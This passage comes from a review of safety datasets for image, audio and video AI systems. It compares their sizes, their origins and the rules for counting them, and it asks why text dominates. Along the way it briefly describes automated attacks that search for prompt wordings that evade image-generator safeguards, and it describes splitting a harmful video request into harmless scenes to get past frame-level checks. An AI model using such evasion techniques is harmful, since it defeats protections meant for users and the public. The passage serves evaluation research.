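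The figures count written prompts, and the review describes only one dataset, ART, as pairing its prompts with pictures. A tester feeds the prompts to an image generator and then judges the pictures it produces. The main safety datasets for image generators are therefore mostly text, and "image" refers to the output of the system being tested.

Two datasets supply 85% of the prompts, and software wrote the prompts in both. The larger, SafeGenExplicit56k (55,993 prompts), started from explicit pictures. One model wrote several captions for each picture, and another picked the caption that matched best. The captioning model introduced errors, such as the meaningless word "araffe", which occurs nearly 3,000 times. For CoPro (46,072 prompts), a language model wrote prompts around a list of unsafe concepts.

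The smaller datasets come from more varied sources. I2P (4,522 prompts) takes its prompts from real-world use, and Adversarial Nibbler (924) collects the entries to a public challenge. P4D (4,467), MMA-Diffusion (812) and SneakyPrompt (200) come from automated attacks, which search for wordings that get past an image generator's safeguards.

The creators had labelled their prompts inconsistently, so Bavalatti's group used GPT-4o mini to reclassify them all. It assigned each prompt to one of 16 risk categories from a published taxonomy, to "benign", or to a category for other harms. About 49% of the prompts concerned sexual content, and no other harmful category exceeded 7.72%. The benign category held 25.6%, including some prompts with harmless wording but a harmful aim. About 98% of all prompts were in English.

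The group checked 1,316 of the labels by hand. GPT-4o mini was right for 96% of the prompts it had labelled as sexual content, but for only about 40% to 80% of those in most other harmful categories. The large share of sexual content is therefore reliable, while the shares of the rarer harms are rough estimates.

Even the reliable figure for the share of sexual prompts depends heavily on one dataset, SafeGenExplicit56k, which accounts for 47% of all the prompts and is largely sexual. Without it, the share would probably be closer to a tenth than a half. A developer who combines all eight datasets to train a filter will get mostly sexual prompts. CoPro, ART and P4D are each better balanced.

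More datasets have appeared since. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 earlier benchmarks for systems that generate images or video. Five of them test image generators, and of those only I2P is also among Bavalatti's eight. The two lists together contain 12 datasets for image generators, and there are probably more. The oldest is I2P, from 2023, so these datasets are recent, but they are no longer few. Bavalatti's eight are not small either, with a median of about 4,500 prompts.

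All 12 take only text as input, whereas newer systems also edit pictures that a user supplies. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) address this in *UniSAFE*, a benchmark for unified models, which can both read and produce text and images. They started from descriptions of harmful results and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write several routes to each one. A harmful picture has four routes: a text prompt, an edit to an existing picture, a combination of several pictures, and a conversation that changes a picture step by step. A harmful text has three. The 2,007 scenarios, 781 for pictures and 1,226 for texts, produce 6,802 items.

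The four picture tasks are directly comparable because the intended picture stays the same. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of the plain text prompts and 34.8% of the requests to combine pictures. Its rates for text output were much lower, at 5.5% to 12.7%, but those tests used different scenarios, so the contrast between text and pictures is less certain. *UniSAFE* appeared in March 2026, and *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) introduced another safety benchmark for unified models a month later.

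### Image understanding

Datasets for vision-language models have grown the most. Two papers from 2026 have the fullest comparison tables. Together they cover 13 datasets, including their own, all from 2024 or later. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* is older, but it tests classifiers rather than assistants that answer questions.

*VLSU*, by Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) at Apple, and *SafeAtlas-VL*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), both include tables of dataset sizes, but some of the sizes differ. MM-SafetyBench, from 2024, has 1,680 items in *VLSU* and 5,040 in *SafeAtlas-VL*. The larger figure is exactly three times the smaller, which suggests that *VLSU* counts questions and *SafeAtlas-VL* counts every pairing of a question with one of three pictures. VLGuard has 1,000 items in *VLSU* and about 3,000 in *SafeAtlas-VL*, probably because *VLSU* counts only the test set.

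The choice of unit affects claims about progress. Palaskar and colleagues write that their dataset, with 8,187 items, is more than five times the size of MM-SafetyBench and four times that of VLSBench, which has 2,241. Their table gives ratios of 4.9 and 3.7. If MM-SafetyBench is counted as 5,040 items, the first ratio is 1.6.

VLSU's design addresses weaknesses in earlier datasets. MM-SafetyBench pairs computer-generated pictures with questions from templates. In many such tests, the question alone reveals the harm, so a model can pass without using the picture. VLSBench removes the revealing wording, but 67% of its pictures are synthetic and its changes to the questions follow templates.

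For VLSU, a language model suggested things to search for, such as the rooftop of a tall building. The researchers retrieved existing photographs of these things, and a model wrote questions to go with each photograph. People then rated the photograph, the question and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. One of Palaskar's co-authors rated the photographs, and trained graders from a pool of 225 rated the questions and pairs, usually with three graders per item. For example, a photograph of a rooftop and the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each safe, but the pair is unsafe because it suggests suicide.

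The photograph, the question and the pair each receive one of three ratings, which gives 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occur. Models recognised about 90% of the items in which all three were unsafe. When the photograph and question were each safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%.

The dataset has far fewer items of this last kind than its total suggests. Only 126 of the 28,367 comparisons between two graders in its agreement statistics concern items with two safe parts and an unsafe whole, which implies a few dozen such items out of 8,187. Two smaller datasets, SIUO with 167 items and MSTS with 400, consist only of such cases. So there are still few tests for the kind of harm that most clearly requires a picture, even though the totals for image understanding are not small.

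Existing datasets leave significant gaps in coverage even when combined. For *USB*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) pooled benchmarks, sorted them into 244 combinations of 61 risk categories and four types of interaction between modalities, and filled the gaps with synthetic items. Many datasets evidently cover the same combinations.

SafeAtlas-VL, released in August 2026, has 1,503,284 training items, so the training data can't be called small. That is about 15 times as many as SPA-VL (100,788), the largest earlier dataset in its comparison table. The researchers collected more than 200 million photographs from the web and generated more pictures from 1.1 million written descriptions. They kept those that matched descriptions of 55 kinds of harm. Vision-language models then wrote requests about the pictures and responses to the requests.

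An item in SafeAtlas-VL may be a picture alone (228,727 items), a picture with a request (528,916), or a picture with a request and a response (745,641). The same picture can appear in many items. The dataset has 746,895 distinct pictures, which is still about 25 times the number of prompts and responses in Aegis 2.0.

Software also did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o judged the pictures, and the researchers discarded those on which their judgments differed. For requests and responses, the researchers combined the verdicts of three existing safety filters into a five-level scale, with unanimous verdicts at the ends and split verdicts in between. Human reviewers checked 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct. That is good for a training set, but at that rate the whole dataset would contain roughly 85,000 errors. Any errors common to all three filters would also enter the labels unnoticed.

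### Audio

Nobody seems to have published a review of audio safety datasets comparable to the one for image generators. *OmniGuard* gives a rough indication of what is available. In that paper, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used 15 datasets to test a filter for harmful content in any modality. Five contain text, three images, two video and two audio, and the other three combine text with another modality.

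One of the two audio datasets was MuTox, a 2024 collection of toxic speech. Zhu's group made the other by running the text dataset WildGuardMix through a speech synthesiser. For audio combined with text, they used AIAH, which other researchers had built to attack audio models. They built their own training set of over 210,000 samples across all modalities because no existing set covered them all.

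Starting from text is common practice. Three papers on the safety of audio models show what researchers do with the same kind of material:

| Work | Written requests | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) | 520 from AdvBench | Synthesised them in six emotions, five of them at three strengths, with the speaker's characteristics fixed |
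| *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) | 1,400 from CoSafe, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm | Synthesised them in one neutral female voice with an American accent |
| *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) | 520 from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench | Converted them with Google's text-to-speech service |

Two of the three test sets start from the same 520 requests, so the three together use 2,859 different requests. All of these come from text benchmarks and are read aloud, which is why the test sets are ordinary in size.

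The emotion study has 16 synthetic voice versions of every AdvBench request, or 8,320 recordings, and can show whether an angry or fearful voice changes a model's answer, which no text test could do. The CoSafe recordings, also synthetic, deliberately keep the voice the same, so that any difference from a model's answers to the written version comes from speech in general. They can't show whether a model treats accents differently.

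Fewer datasets include speech in which the voice itself creates the risk, as in the recordings by Yang and colleagues and the child's requests in *VoxSafeBench*.

The range of languages is also narrow. RedVox, a 2026 dataset from the Italian machine translation group FBK-MT, is an exception. It has 1,359 entries in English, 519 in German and 354 in Spanish, as well as a French part.

Audio datasets are few and mostly recent, and they contain little original content. The main older exception is synthetic speech detection, for which Fake-or-Real has existed since 2019.

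### Video

More video safety datasets test systems that generate video than systems that watch it. The table by Jiang and colleagues lists 11 earlier benchmarks, and seven of them involve video output. Of those seven, SafeSora and T2VSafetyBench date from 2024, two others from 2025 and three from 2026. DeepMind's repository had no benchmarks involving video output at the end of 2023.

Growth was probably easier for video generation than for audio because a test for a video generator does not need any video. Four of the seven benchmarks give the system only text, and the other three give it text and a picture, although recent generators also accept sound recordings and existing videos.

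A video can also be harmful as a sequence when no single picture in it is. A user can split a harmful event into scenes that are each harmless and ask the generator to show them in order. A checker that looks at individual frames could approve every one. SceneSplit, one of the 2026 benchmarks, tests for this kind of request.

For systems that take video as input, OmniGuard's test suite contains SafeWatch-Bench, SafeSora and Video-SafetyBench, which combines video with text. SafeSora is listed in Jiang's table as a test for generators and used in Zhu's paper to test a filter that classifies finished videos. Both uses are legitimate, so a count by modality could place it under text input or video input.

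Video and text can be harmless separately but harmful together, as can a photograph and its caption. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a video of police on patrol with the question "How to overcome obstacles". Together, they may be a request for help in evading the police.

*OutSafe-Bench* (2025) covers Chinese and English text, images, audio and video in one benchmark. Most of the nine models tested had their highest risk scores on video. The test items differ between modalities, so the scores are not a controlled comparison, but they give no reason to think that video needs fewer tests than text.

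### Several modalities at once

A dataset can cover several modalities without combining them. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) built *AssurAI*, a Korean dataset, partly because most safety datasets consist only of text. Its 11,480 items are all written prompts, of which 9,560 (83%) ask for text output, 1,160 for images, 430 for video and 330 for audio.

Specialists wrote the first tenth of the items and crowd workers wrote the rest. Three people annotated each item. The trial runs show how much harder it is to score anything other than text. Lim and colleagues transcribed the spoken answers and had a language model judge the transcripts, which omit tone of voice. They judged each video on a single frame, which leaves out anything that depends on the order of events. They present these results as exploratory because the trial used a prototype dataset. They also did not calibrate the AI judge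 of the pictures and videos against human ratings.

MCBench, a June 2026 benchmark by Luong and colleagues, combines a picture, a sound clip and a sentence in every item. Its abstract gives the size as 1,196 pairs of safe and unsafe scenarios, but the category counts add up to 1,196 single scenarios, or 598 pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, and other models generated the pictures and six-second sound events, which Luong's group joined or overlaid. Gemini refused to draw some scenes, including some about child safety, and the group dropped those scenarios. A benchmark made with commercial generators may therefore have gaps where the harm is most serious.

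Multi2AV-Safety, from August 2026, has the widest range of input combinations. Jiang's group built it for generators that produce video with sound from any mixture of text, images, audio and video. Its 11,024 requests cover all 11 possible combinations of two or more of these modalities. About 80% of the requests use two modalities, and 675 use all four. About 6,350 include audio and 5,500 include video, so it is a substantial test set for both.

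The researchers recorded which parts of each request were harmful on their own. In 2,350 requests every part was harmful, and in 7,224 only some parts were. Only 1,450 requests consist of parts that are all harmless until a system combines them. The researchers took many of the openly harmful requests from I2P, SafeSora and other existing datasets.

Scoring the results took a lot of human work. Four generators produced 32,592 outputs, and three AI judges all agreed on only 62% of them. The judges also missed harm that came from picture and sound together. Jiang's group had three experts rate every output instead, and all three agreed on 96%.

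Omni-SafetyBench, by Pan and colleagues, has more than twice as many items, but all of them are versions of 972 requests. Datasets that combine three or four modalities are still few and very recent, but they are no longer small, at least as test sets.

### The main datasets side by side

| Dataset | Date | Size | Input | Output | Source of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 2023 | 4,522 | Text | Image | Real-world prompts |
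| CoPro | 2024 | 46,072 | Text | Image | Language model |
| SafeGenExplicit56k | 2024 | 55,993 | Text | Image | Machine captions of explicit pictures |
| MM-SafetyBench | 2024 | 1,680 or 5,040 | Image and text | Text | Generated pictures, template questions |
| VLSBench | 2025 | 2,241 | Image and text | Text | Mostly generated pictures |
| VLSU | 2026 | 8,187 | Image and text | Text | Existing photographs, machine-written questions, human ratings |
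| SafeAtlas-VL | August 2026 | 1,503,284 | Image, alone or with text | Safety rating | Web and generated pictures, machine-written text and labels |
| UniSAFE | March 2026 | 6,802 | Text and images | Text or image | Language model, with selection by experts |
| CoSafe requests as speech | March 2026 | 1,400 | Audio | Text | Synthetic speech from a text dataset |
| RedVox | 2026 | 2,232 plus French | Audio | Text or audio | Red teaming in four languages |
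| AssurAI | November 2025 | 11,480 | Text | Text, image, video or audio | Experts and crowd workers |
| MCBench | June 2026 | 1,196 | Image, audio and text | Safety rating | Generated pictures and sounds |
| Multi2AV-Safety | August 2026 | 11,024 | Two or more of the four | Video with sound | Existing datasets and generated material, with expert review |

The size of the datasets in this table depends heavily on how much of the work people did. VLSU, AssurAI and Multi2AV-Safety, whose items people reviewed or rated throughout, each have between 8,000 and 11,500 items. The three larger datasets consist of machine-written text, and the largest also has machine-made labels. Generators now make it easy to add pictures, voices and video clips by the thousand, but people still have to decide whether a given combination is harmful, which limits how fast the carefully checked datasets can grow.

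## How counting rules change the result

The published counts differ partly because they were made using different rules. An invented collection of ten datasets, small enough to check by hand, shows how much the rules alone can change the count.

| Kind of dataset | Number | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 6 | Text | Text |
| Written prompts for an image generator | 1 | Text | Image |
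| Images with questions | 1 | Image and text | Text |
| Spoken prompts answered in text | 1 | Audio | Text |
| Hateful videos | 1 | Video | None |

The hateful videos have no model outputs because nobody has tested them on a generative model. The researchers who collected them used them to train a classifier. Here is text's share of the collection under five counting rules.

| Rule | Datasets in the count | Text datasets | Text's share |
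|---|---|---|---|
| Output modality, generative systems only | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Input modality, generative systems only | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Input modality, with the video set | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Text on both sides, with the video set | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Catalogue of text chat only | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Classifying datasets by output counts the images with questions and the spoken prompts as text, because the model answers them in writing. Classifying by input excludes those two and includes the image generator's prompts. If a text dataset must have text as both input and output, only the six chat sets qualify. Depending on the rule, the non-text share of the same datasets ranges from 11% to 40%.

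The 100% figure is the easiest to misread. It is correct for the six datasets in the catalogue, but the entry rule guaranteed it. Similarly, the list that Röttger and colleagues compiled is all text because of its entry rule.

### Input or output

Which rule gives text the larger share depends on the collection. Only the output rule counts a dataset as text if it pairs a non-text input with a written answer, and only the input rule does so if it pairs a written prompt with a non-text result. The invented collection has two datasets of the first kind and one of the second, so the output rule gives the higher figure.

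Counting by input would probably have the opposite effect on DeepMind's repository, raising text's share. The repository has 24 rows with text output and an image or speech input, but 33 rows with image output. If all 33 used written prompts, text would make up about 77% of the 250 rows, compared with 73% by the team's own method. Requiring text for both input and output would give about 64%.

Whether to count datasets by input or output depends on what the reader needs to know. A company with an image generator needs to know how many datasets test image output. A company with a voice assistant needs to know how many use spoken input, but counting by output groups these with the text datasets. It also adds every new dataset of photographs for a vision-language model to the text total. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that later surveys could list image-to-text evaluations separately from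 text-to-text ones, which would solve this problem.

Counts need a rule for mixed inputs, because one researcher might classify an image with a question as an image and another as both image and text. If each dataset gets one entry for every modality in its input, the ten datasets produce 11 entries, eight of them text (73%). Nine of the ten datasets have text in the input or output. "Mostly text" can therefore mean that most datasets contain only text or that most contain some text.

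Hugging Face uses another rule. According to its *Hub documentation*, the site detects a dataset's modality from its files, and the owner can override the result with a tag. A list of written prompts for an image generator would normally be labeled text. A similar list with sample pictures would be labeled both text and image, although a tester could use the two lists in the same way. Searching the site by modality is quick, but the results depend on how people packaged their data.

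### One dataset, 24 or 972

Omni-SafetyBench shows why the unit of counting matters as much as the modality. Pan and colleagues took 972 harmful requests from five existing datasets and rendered each in 24 forms. SALAD-Bench, which is all text, supplied 439 of the requests, and the rest came from datasets that include pictures, recordings or video. The researchers rewrote every request as text, including the 159 from a video dataset, then extracted its key phrase and rendered the phrase in new forms, including video.

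Four of the 24 forms use a single modality, eight combine text with one other, and twelve combine text and sound with a picture or a video. Each form contains all 972 requests, so the total is 23,328 items.

A reviewer could count this as one dataset, as 24, or as nothing new because the requests already exist elsewhere. The table shows how each choice would affect the invented collection. The input column includes the hateful videos, but the output column does not.

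| Treatment of Omni-SafetyBench | Text's share by input | Text's share by output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| One dataset | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 24 datasets | 8 of 34 (24%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Counting the same benchmark as 24 makes the collection look overwhelmingly non-text by input and almost entirely text by output. Few real datasets are this extreme, but counting one benchmark many times can easily overwhelm a small total for audio or video in the same way.

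The argument for counting 24 is that the forms give different results. Pan's group combined each model's rates of harmful answers and refusals into a safety score from 0 to 1. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 0.78 but scored 0.60 on its worst form, a generated picture with speech over noise. MiniCPM-o 2.6, a smaller open model, averaged 0.43 but scored 0.19 when the picture combined a generated scene with written words. The worst form differed between models, so no single form could represent the rest.

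However, the benchmark's main purpose is to test whether a model treats the same request alike in every form, which requires keeping the forms together. It measures consistency as e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the model's 24 safety scores, so a model with identical scores would get 1. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 0.82, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04, and VITA-1.5 got 0.42, or about 0.17. These numbers would mean much less if each form had its own set of requests.

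The argument for 972 is that it counts distinct requests. The malware category has 1,296 items but only 54 requests, so a model that happens to handle those 54 well gets credit for each one 24 times. A catalogue that already lists the five source datasets would also count the same requests twice.

It seems sensible to count the benchmark as one dataset, since Pan's group designed and released it as a unit. In a count of items, 23,328 is misleading unless 972 appears beside it. This applies to the group's own comparison table, which lists 23,328 in the same column as the 500 items of FigStep, a benchmark of written requests turned into pictures.

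Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by counting kinds of case instead. Each of their 244 kinds pairs a risk category with a place where the risk can lie: in both image and text, in the image alone, in the text alone, or only in the two together. They counted a kind as covered if it had more than 20 usable items. The 13 benchmarks they pooled, about 45,300 items in total, covered 59.8% of the kinds. JailBreakV_28K covered 30.7% with about 13,000 items, and two smaller benchmarks covered none. Repeating a request many times does little to raise coverage, because a kind that already has enough items can't be covered again. But the result depends on the researchers' list of 61 risk categories, and a coarser list would make the same pool look more complete.

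### Do converted prompts count as coverage?

Most of Omni-SafetyBench consists of converted prompts, as do many of the speech datasets. Whether to count converted prompts towards the total for a new modality is the most contestable decision in this kind of counting, because it most affects audio, which has the smallest totals.

The best reason to count converted prompts is that models respond to them differently than to the written originals. When Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between two equally qualified people described in words, the two Gemini models gave a fair answer 4 to 25 percentage points less often in speech than in writing. Safety training on text also carries over only partly to other modalities. When Pan's group trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on HH-Harmless, a text-only safety dataset, the training closed 48% of the gap to a perfect safety score on written requests, but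 only 25% when the request was partly in a picture and 37% when it was partly in speech. The researchers needed converted prompts to measure that difference, because unrelated sets of requests might differ in difficulty.

Conversion is also more work than it may seem. In the first round, two AI judges accepted 80.6% of Pan's generated pictures and 73.5% of the generated videos as faithful to the request. The most common fault was a missing object. After a second round, people still had to decide 96 cases.

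The case against is that a model can refuse the spoken version of a harmful written request by recognising the words, so the test measures much the same thing as the text test did. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in datasets that pair pictures with text. A safety filter judged each pair, then the text without the picture. In four datasets, the filter judged between 31% and 91% of the pairs harmful, and for all but 0.27 to 0.91 percentage points of that share, it judged the text alone harmful too.

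Hu's group then fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, on text examples only. Its share of safe responses on VLSafe, one of the four datasets, rose from 25.3% to 99.6%, while the best method using pictures reached 99.9%. So a dataset can contain many pictures and still hardly test whether a model understands them. On Hu's own benchmark, where the text does not reveal the harm, text-only training did worse than training with pictures.

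The filter's results cover only the pairs that it recognised as harmful. It let through about 69% of the pairs from the multimodal part of HarmBench, and some of those might be the cases in which the picture matters. Even so, a gap of less than one point in all four datasets is hard to explain unless the text usually reveals the harm.

Converted speech can also lack features of real conversation. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark for audio models that judge whether a conversation is safe, acknowledges that its synthetic dialogues have less noise and fewer hesitations, interruptions, overlaps and accents than real ones. To test the effect, Wang's group had people record some of the same scripts. In four comparisons, average scores for the recordings differed from those for synthetic speech by only 2.4 to 3.2 points. This suggests that the synthetic voices had little effect on scores, but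 people reading a script also interrupt each other less than they would in spontaneous conversation.

Conversion can also narrow a dataset unintentionally. Wang's group discarded clips that a speech recogniser transcribed with an error rate above 5%. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, but at most 5.3% of the clips in any variety of Chinese.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing where an item came from with whether its harm depends on the modality. In one item from Wang's benchmark, a child asks about a power drill. The voice is synthetic and reads a written script, so the item is a conversion, yet the risk exists only in the sound. Of the benchmark's 26,372 items, only 2,931 (11%) are entirely human recordings, while 10,124 (38%) have harmless words and a risk that a listener must hear. A reviewer who rejects all synthetic speech would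 count the 11%, while one who rejects everything a text test could have caught would count the 38%.

The dependence question is more useful for measuring the modality gap. Wang's group answered it while building its dataset by showing each transcript, without audio, to a text model and then to a human reviewer, and rewriting or dropping any that seemed risky. Hu's comparison, with and without the picture, answers it for existing datasets. Datasets that fail such a check should still be counted, since they can show that a safeguard works in writing but not in speech. They should have a separate line, however, so that a year's output of old prompts run through a speech synthesiser is not mistaken for new research on voices.

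There is some evidence that converting a dataset to other modalities adds less to training than to testing. Pan's group converted two safety training sets into four combinations of modalities and trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on each version. Training on the converted versions worked only slightly better than training on the originals.

### Datasets that reviews leave out

The hateful videos in the invented example have real counterparts. Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind required results from a generative system, and in a footnote they cite three works on harm in video that don't meet this requirement. One is a 2022 dataset of religious hate speech and extremism on YouTube. Another is HateMM (Das and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for detecting hateful videos.

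A dataset can start to meet DeepMind's rule after its release without changing. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and Fu, 2026) uses a language model to find the hateful moments in videos from HateMM and a similar dataset, MultiHateClip. The method describes a video's images, speech, on-screen text, music and context separately, and the model uses these descriptions to score each frame. A reviewer who applied the rule today could include HateMM, but would have to decide whether to date it to 2023 or 2026.

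Hateful meme detection has also moved toward text generation. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes recent work in which a model receives a meme and generates one word, "benign" or "hateful". A rule that classifies datasets strictly by output modality would count a meme collection used this way as a text dataset.

There is a fair argument for leaving detection datasets out of a count of safety tests for chatbots or generators, because they test whether a program can recognise harm in other people's material, not whether it might cause harm itself. But developers also need filters, and a video dataset that trains one is a safety dataset under most definitions. The sample of Yu and colleagues includes many detection datasets for faces and deepfakes.

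Including the old video collections would not necessarily reduce text's share by much. Researchers have also long built datasets of hateful and toxic writing for classifiers, and a reviewer who includes the video collections has to include those too. The invented example exaggerates the effect because it has one video set and no written equivalent.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews safety tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It covers 40 core benchmarks and five "adjacent" works. The tables list all 45, mark the five, and give totals with and without them, so readers can choose their own definition and still compare the figures.

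Searches miss some datasets, so reviewers never consider them. Rauh's group searched for 19 named models or model families, of which ten were language models, three were image generators, four handled speech or music, and two took several kinds of input. That mix reasonably reflects the field in 2023, but a search that starts from it will tend to return papers about language models.

The search terms used by Yu's group favour the vocabulary of chatbot safety and may have missed Fake-or-Real. They do not include "hate", "toxic" or "deepfake", so the search could also miss the YouTube paper that Rauh's group cites. The abstract of Wang's paper, by contrast, contains "benchmark" and four of the safety terms. Recent work on audio and video often uses that vocabulary, unlike older detection work. A search like this one will therefore find new datasets more reliably than old ones and make non-text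 work look more recent than it is.

### What a comparable count should record

Existing documentation formats leave out some of what a reviewer would need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, includes benchmark descriptions with a single field for "primary data modality", so anyone describing a dataset that combines a photo with a question has to choose between image and text. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a questionnaire covering who made an evaluation and when, what it evaluates, what it is built from, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. The fields below would fit into a questionnaire like that. The right-hand column shows the entries for Omni-SafetyBench.

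| Field | What to record | Omni-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every combination of modalities that an item can have | Nine, from text alone to video, audio and text |
| Output | The form of the response under test | Text |
| Dependence | Whether the harm disappears when the item is written out | No, the requests are harmful in writing |
| Origin | Source datasets, and who or what made the words, pictures and sound | Five existing datasets, with software-made pictures, video and speech |
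| Size | Distinct requests, and total items | 972 and 23,328 |
| Systems | What kind of system researchers have tested with it, and since when | 11 models that take text, images, audio and video, since 2025 |
| Versions | First release and later changes | 2025, with a conference version in November 2026 |
| Access | Where to download it, and the licence | GitHub and Hugging Face |

Dependence is the hardest field to fill in from a paper's abstract, but some authors already publish the information a reviewer would need. Wang's group, for instance, labels every item with its transcript, the cue in the audio, the expected behaviour and the source of the recording.

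A count also needs a record of the places searched, the exact search terms, the languages, the cutoff date and the rule for mixed inputs. Yu's group printed its full search query. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in safety evaluation, gives its date range to the day, from 1 January 2018 to 14 June 2026, and follows PRISMA, a reporting standard from medical research, but its search record is available only on request. A public list of rejected datasets, with a reason for each, is just as useful, because a reader who disagrees with an exclusion can put the dataset back and recount.

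## Why text dominates

Researchers have suggested several reasons for the shortage of safety tests for images, audio and video, but have measured very little. They have counted how often new text datasets reuse old ones, and an audit of training data roughly estimates how much text, speech and video machine learning uses in general. Only arguments and a few examples support the other explanations, which are the order in which people adopted AI systems, the cost of making and judging test items, and the lack of tools. Some counts also use search and inclusion rules that favour text, but changing those rules would not close the whole gap.

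There is also less independent evidence for the imbalance than the number of papers mentioning it suggests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 meta-review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. One criticism is that the vast majority of benchmarks focus on text, leaving other modalities largely unexamined. The meta-review cites Weidinger's survey, Rauh's review and SafetyPrompts in support. Weidinger's and Rauh's papers share most of their entries, and SafetyPrompts contains only text by design. All three are also about safety, so they are weak evidence for a claim about benchmarks in general.

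### The order of adoption

Weidinger and colleagues suggested that text systems may have attracted more research on their risks because the systems spread quickly and widely. Rauh and colleagues repeated this and added that wide access to text systems and the immediacy of the risks were "likely" behind the pattern. Their wording is firmer, but neither paper has figures on how many people used each kind of system.

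Widely used systems plausibly attract more safety datasets because their failures are visible and their developers come under pressure to publish safety tests. The timing fits this explanation, since the number of text datasets rose after GPT-3 and again after ChatGPT, and a cluster of tests for image input followed the release of GPT-4V.

However, convincing generators for other modalities already existed. Rauh's group stressed that the capabilities of the time could not explain the gap, and cited work on generated audio going back to 2016. That year, DeepMind's WaveNet produced natural-sounding speech, and by 2020 OpenAI's Jukebox was generating songs. So if the explanation is right, researchers build tests in response to widespread use rather than capability alone.

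DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were both open to the public by the end of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Yet at the end of 2023 the repository had 33 rows for image output, about a fifth of the number for text. This may be because chatbots had many more users by then, but text also had a head start that mass adoption does not explain, since SafetyPrompts has 42 datasets from before 2023 and ChatGPT came out only a month before that year began.

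Röttger and colleagues trace this early work to studies of bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The first datasets in their review, from mid-2018, tested for gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. By 2019 researchers were writing about the "safety" of dialogue agents. Text's lead therefore seems to have begun with the interests of language researchers, and popular chatbots then widened it.

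Rauh's group denied that tests are concentrated in text because harm is concentrated there. They cited evidence that people remember pictures better than words and find misinformation more convincing in audiovisual form, so a harmful picture or video could do more damage than the same content in writing. But total harm also depends on how many people use a system, and the estimate by Yu's group accounted for use by weighting failure rates by the frequency of real requests. If chatbots had far more users in 2023 than voice or image generators did, researchers who studied the most widely used systems were also studying some of the harm. The denial is most convincing as a claim that nobody had compared the modalities and then decided to concentrate on text.

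The adoption explanation could be tested by comparing user numbers for each modality over several years with dated counts of safety datasets. If the explanation is right, datasets for a modality should multiply soon after large numbers of people start using it, and should remain rare where use is low. A modality that still had hardly any safety datasets several years after reaching hundreds of millions of users would be strong evidence against it.

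### Reuse of older datasets

Röttger's group has the best figures on any of these causes. Of the 59 open text datasets from 2024, 34 (57.6%) reused items from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Ten of the 34 consist entirely of older items, such as QHarm, which is a sample from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. The other 24 combine old items with new ones, often by putting the old items into templates or having a language model rewrite them.

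The number of datasets without reused items fell from 33 in 2023 to 25 in 2024, so datasets that reuse items account for the entire increase in the total. The fall is less certain because the search probably missed more datasets from 2024 than from earlier years. Röttger et al. interpret the shift toward reuse as a sign that the field is maturing.

The DeepMind papers give an example of this reuse. The GPT-3 paper adapted a 2019 test for bias in the sentiment of generated text. DeepMind ran the same analysis with more prompts on its Gopher model in 2021, and Google later drew on Gopher's prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity in several languages. According to Rauh's group, reuse is especially common when developers have tight deadlines. A developer in a hurry will find more tests to borrow for text than for audio, and the borrowed version may later appear in a catalogue as another text dataset.

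Reuse can preserve text's lead, but it can't explain how that lead arose. If nine text datasets and one audio dataset each lead to one new dataset in the same modality, there are then 18 text datasets and two audio datasets, and text's share is still 90%. If three of the nine new datasets based on text are instead spoken versions, there are 15 text datasets and five audio datasets, and text's share falls to 75%.

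Researchers often reuse text prompts in other modalities, as in the speech test sets made from AdvBench. A large stock of text therefore makes it easier to build datasets in other modalities, although these consist mostly of converted prompts.

Reuse also happens outside text. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Reuse increases text's lead only if text datasets draw on earlier text more often than image and audio datasets draw on earlier work of any kind. Röttger's group measured reuse only for text, so their figures don't show whether this is true. A similar count showing that almost every speech dataset started from written prompts would suggest that reuse now helps speech at least as much as it helps text.

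### The cost of making and judging items

Text items are easy to produce in large numbers. HolisticBias combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. Of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts, 26 use templates. Language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5, wrote every item in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023.

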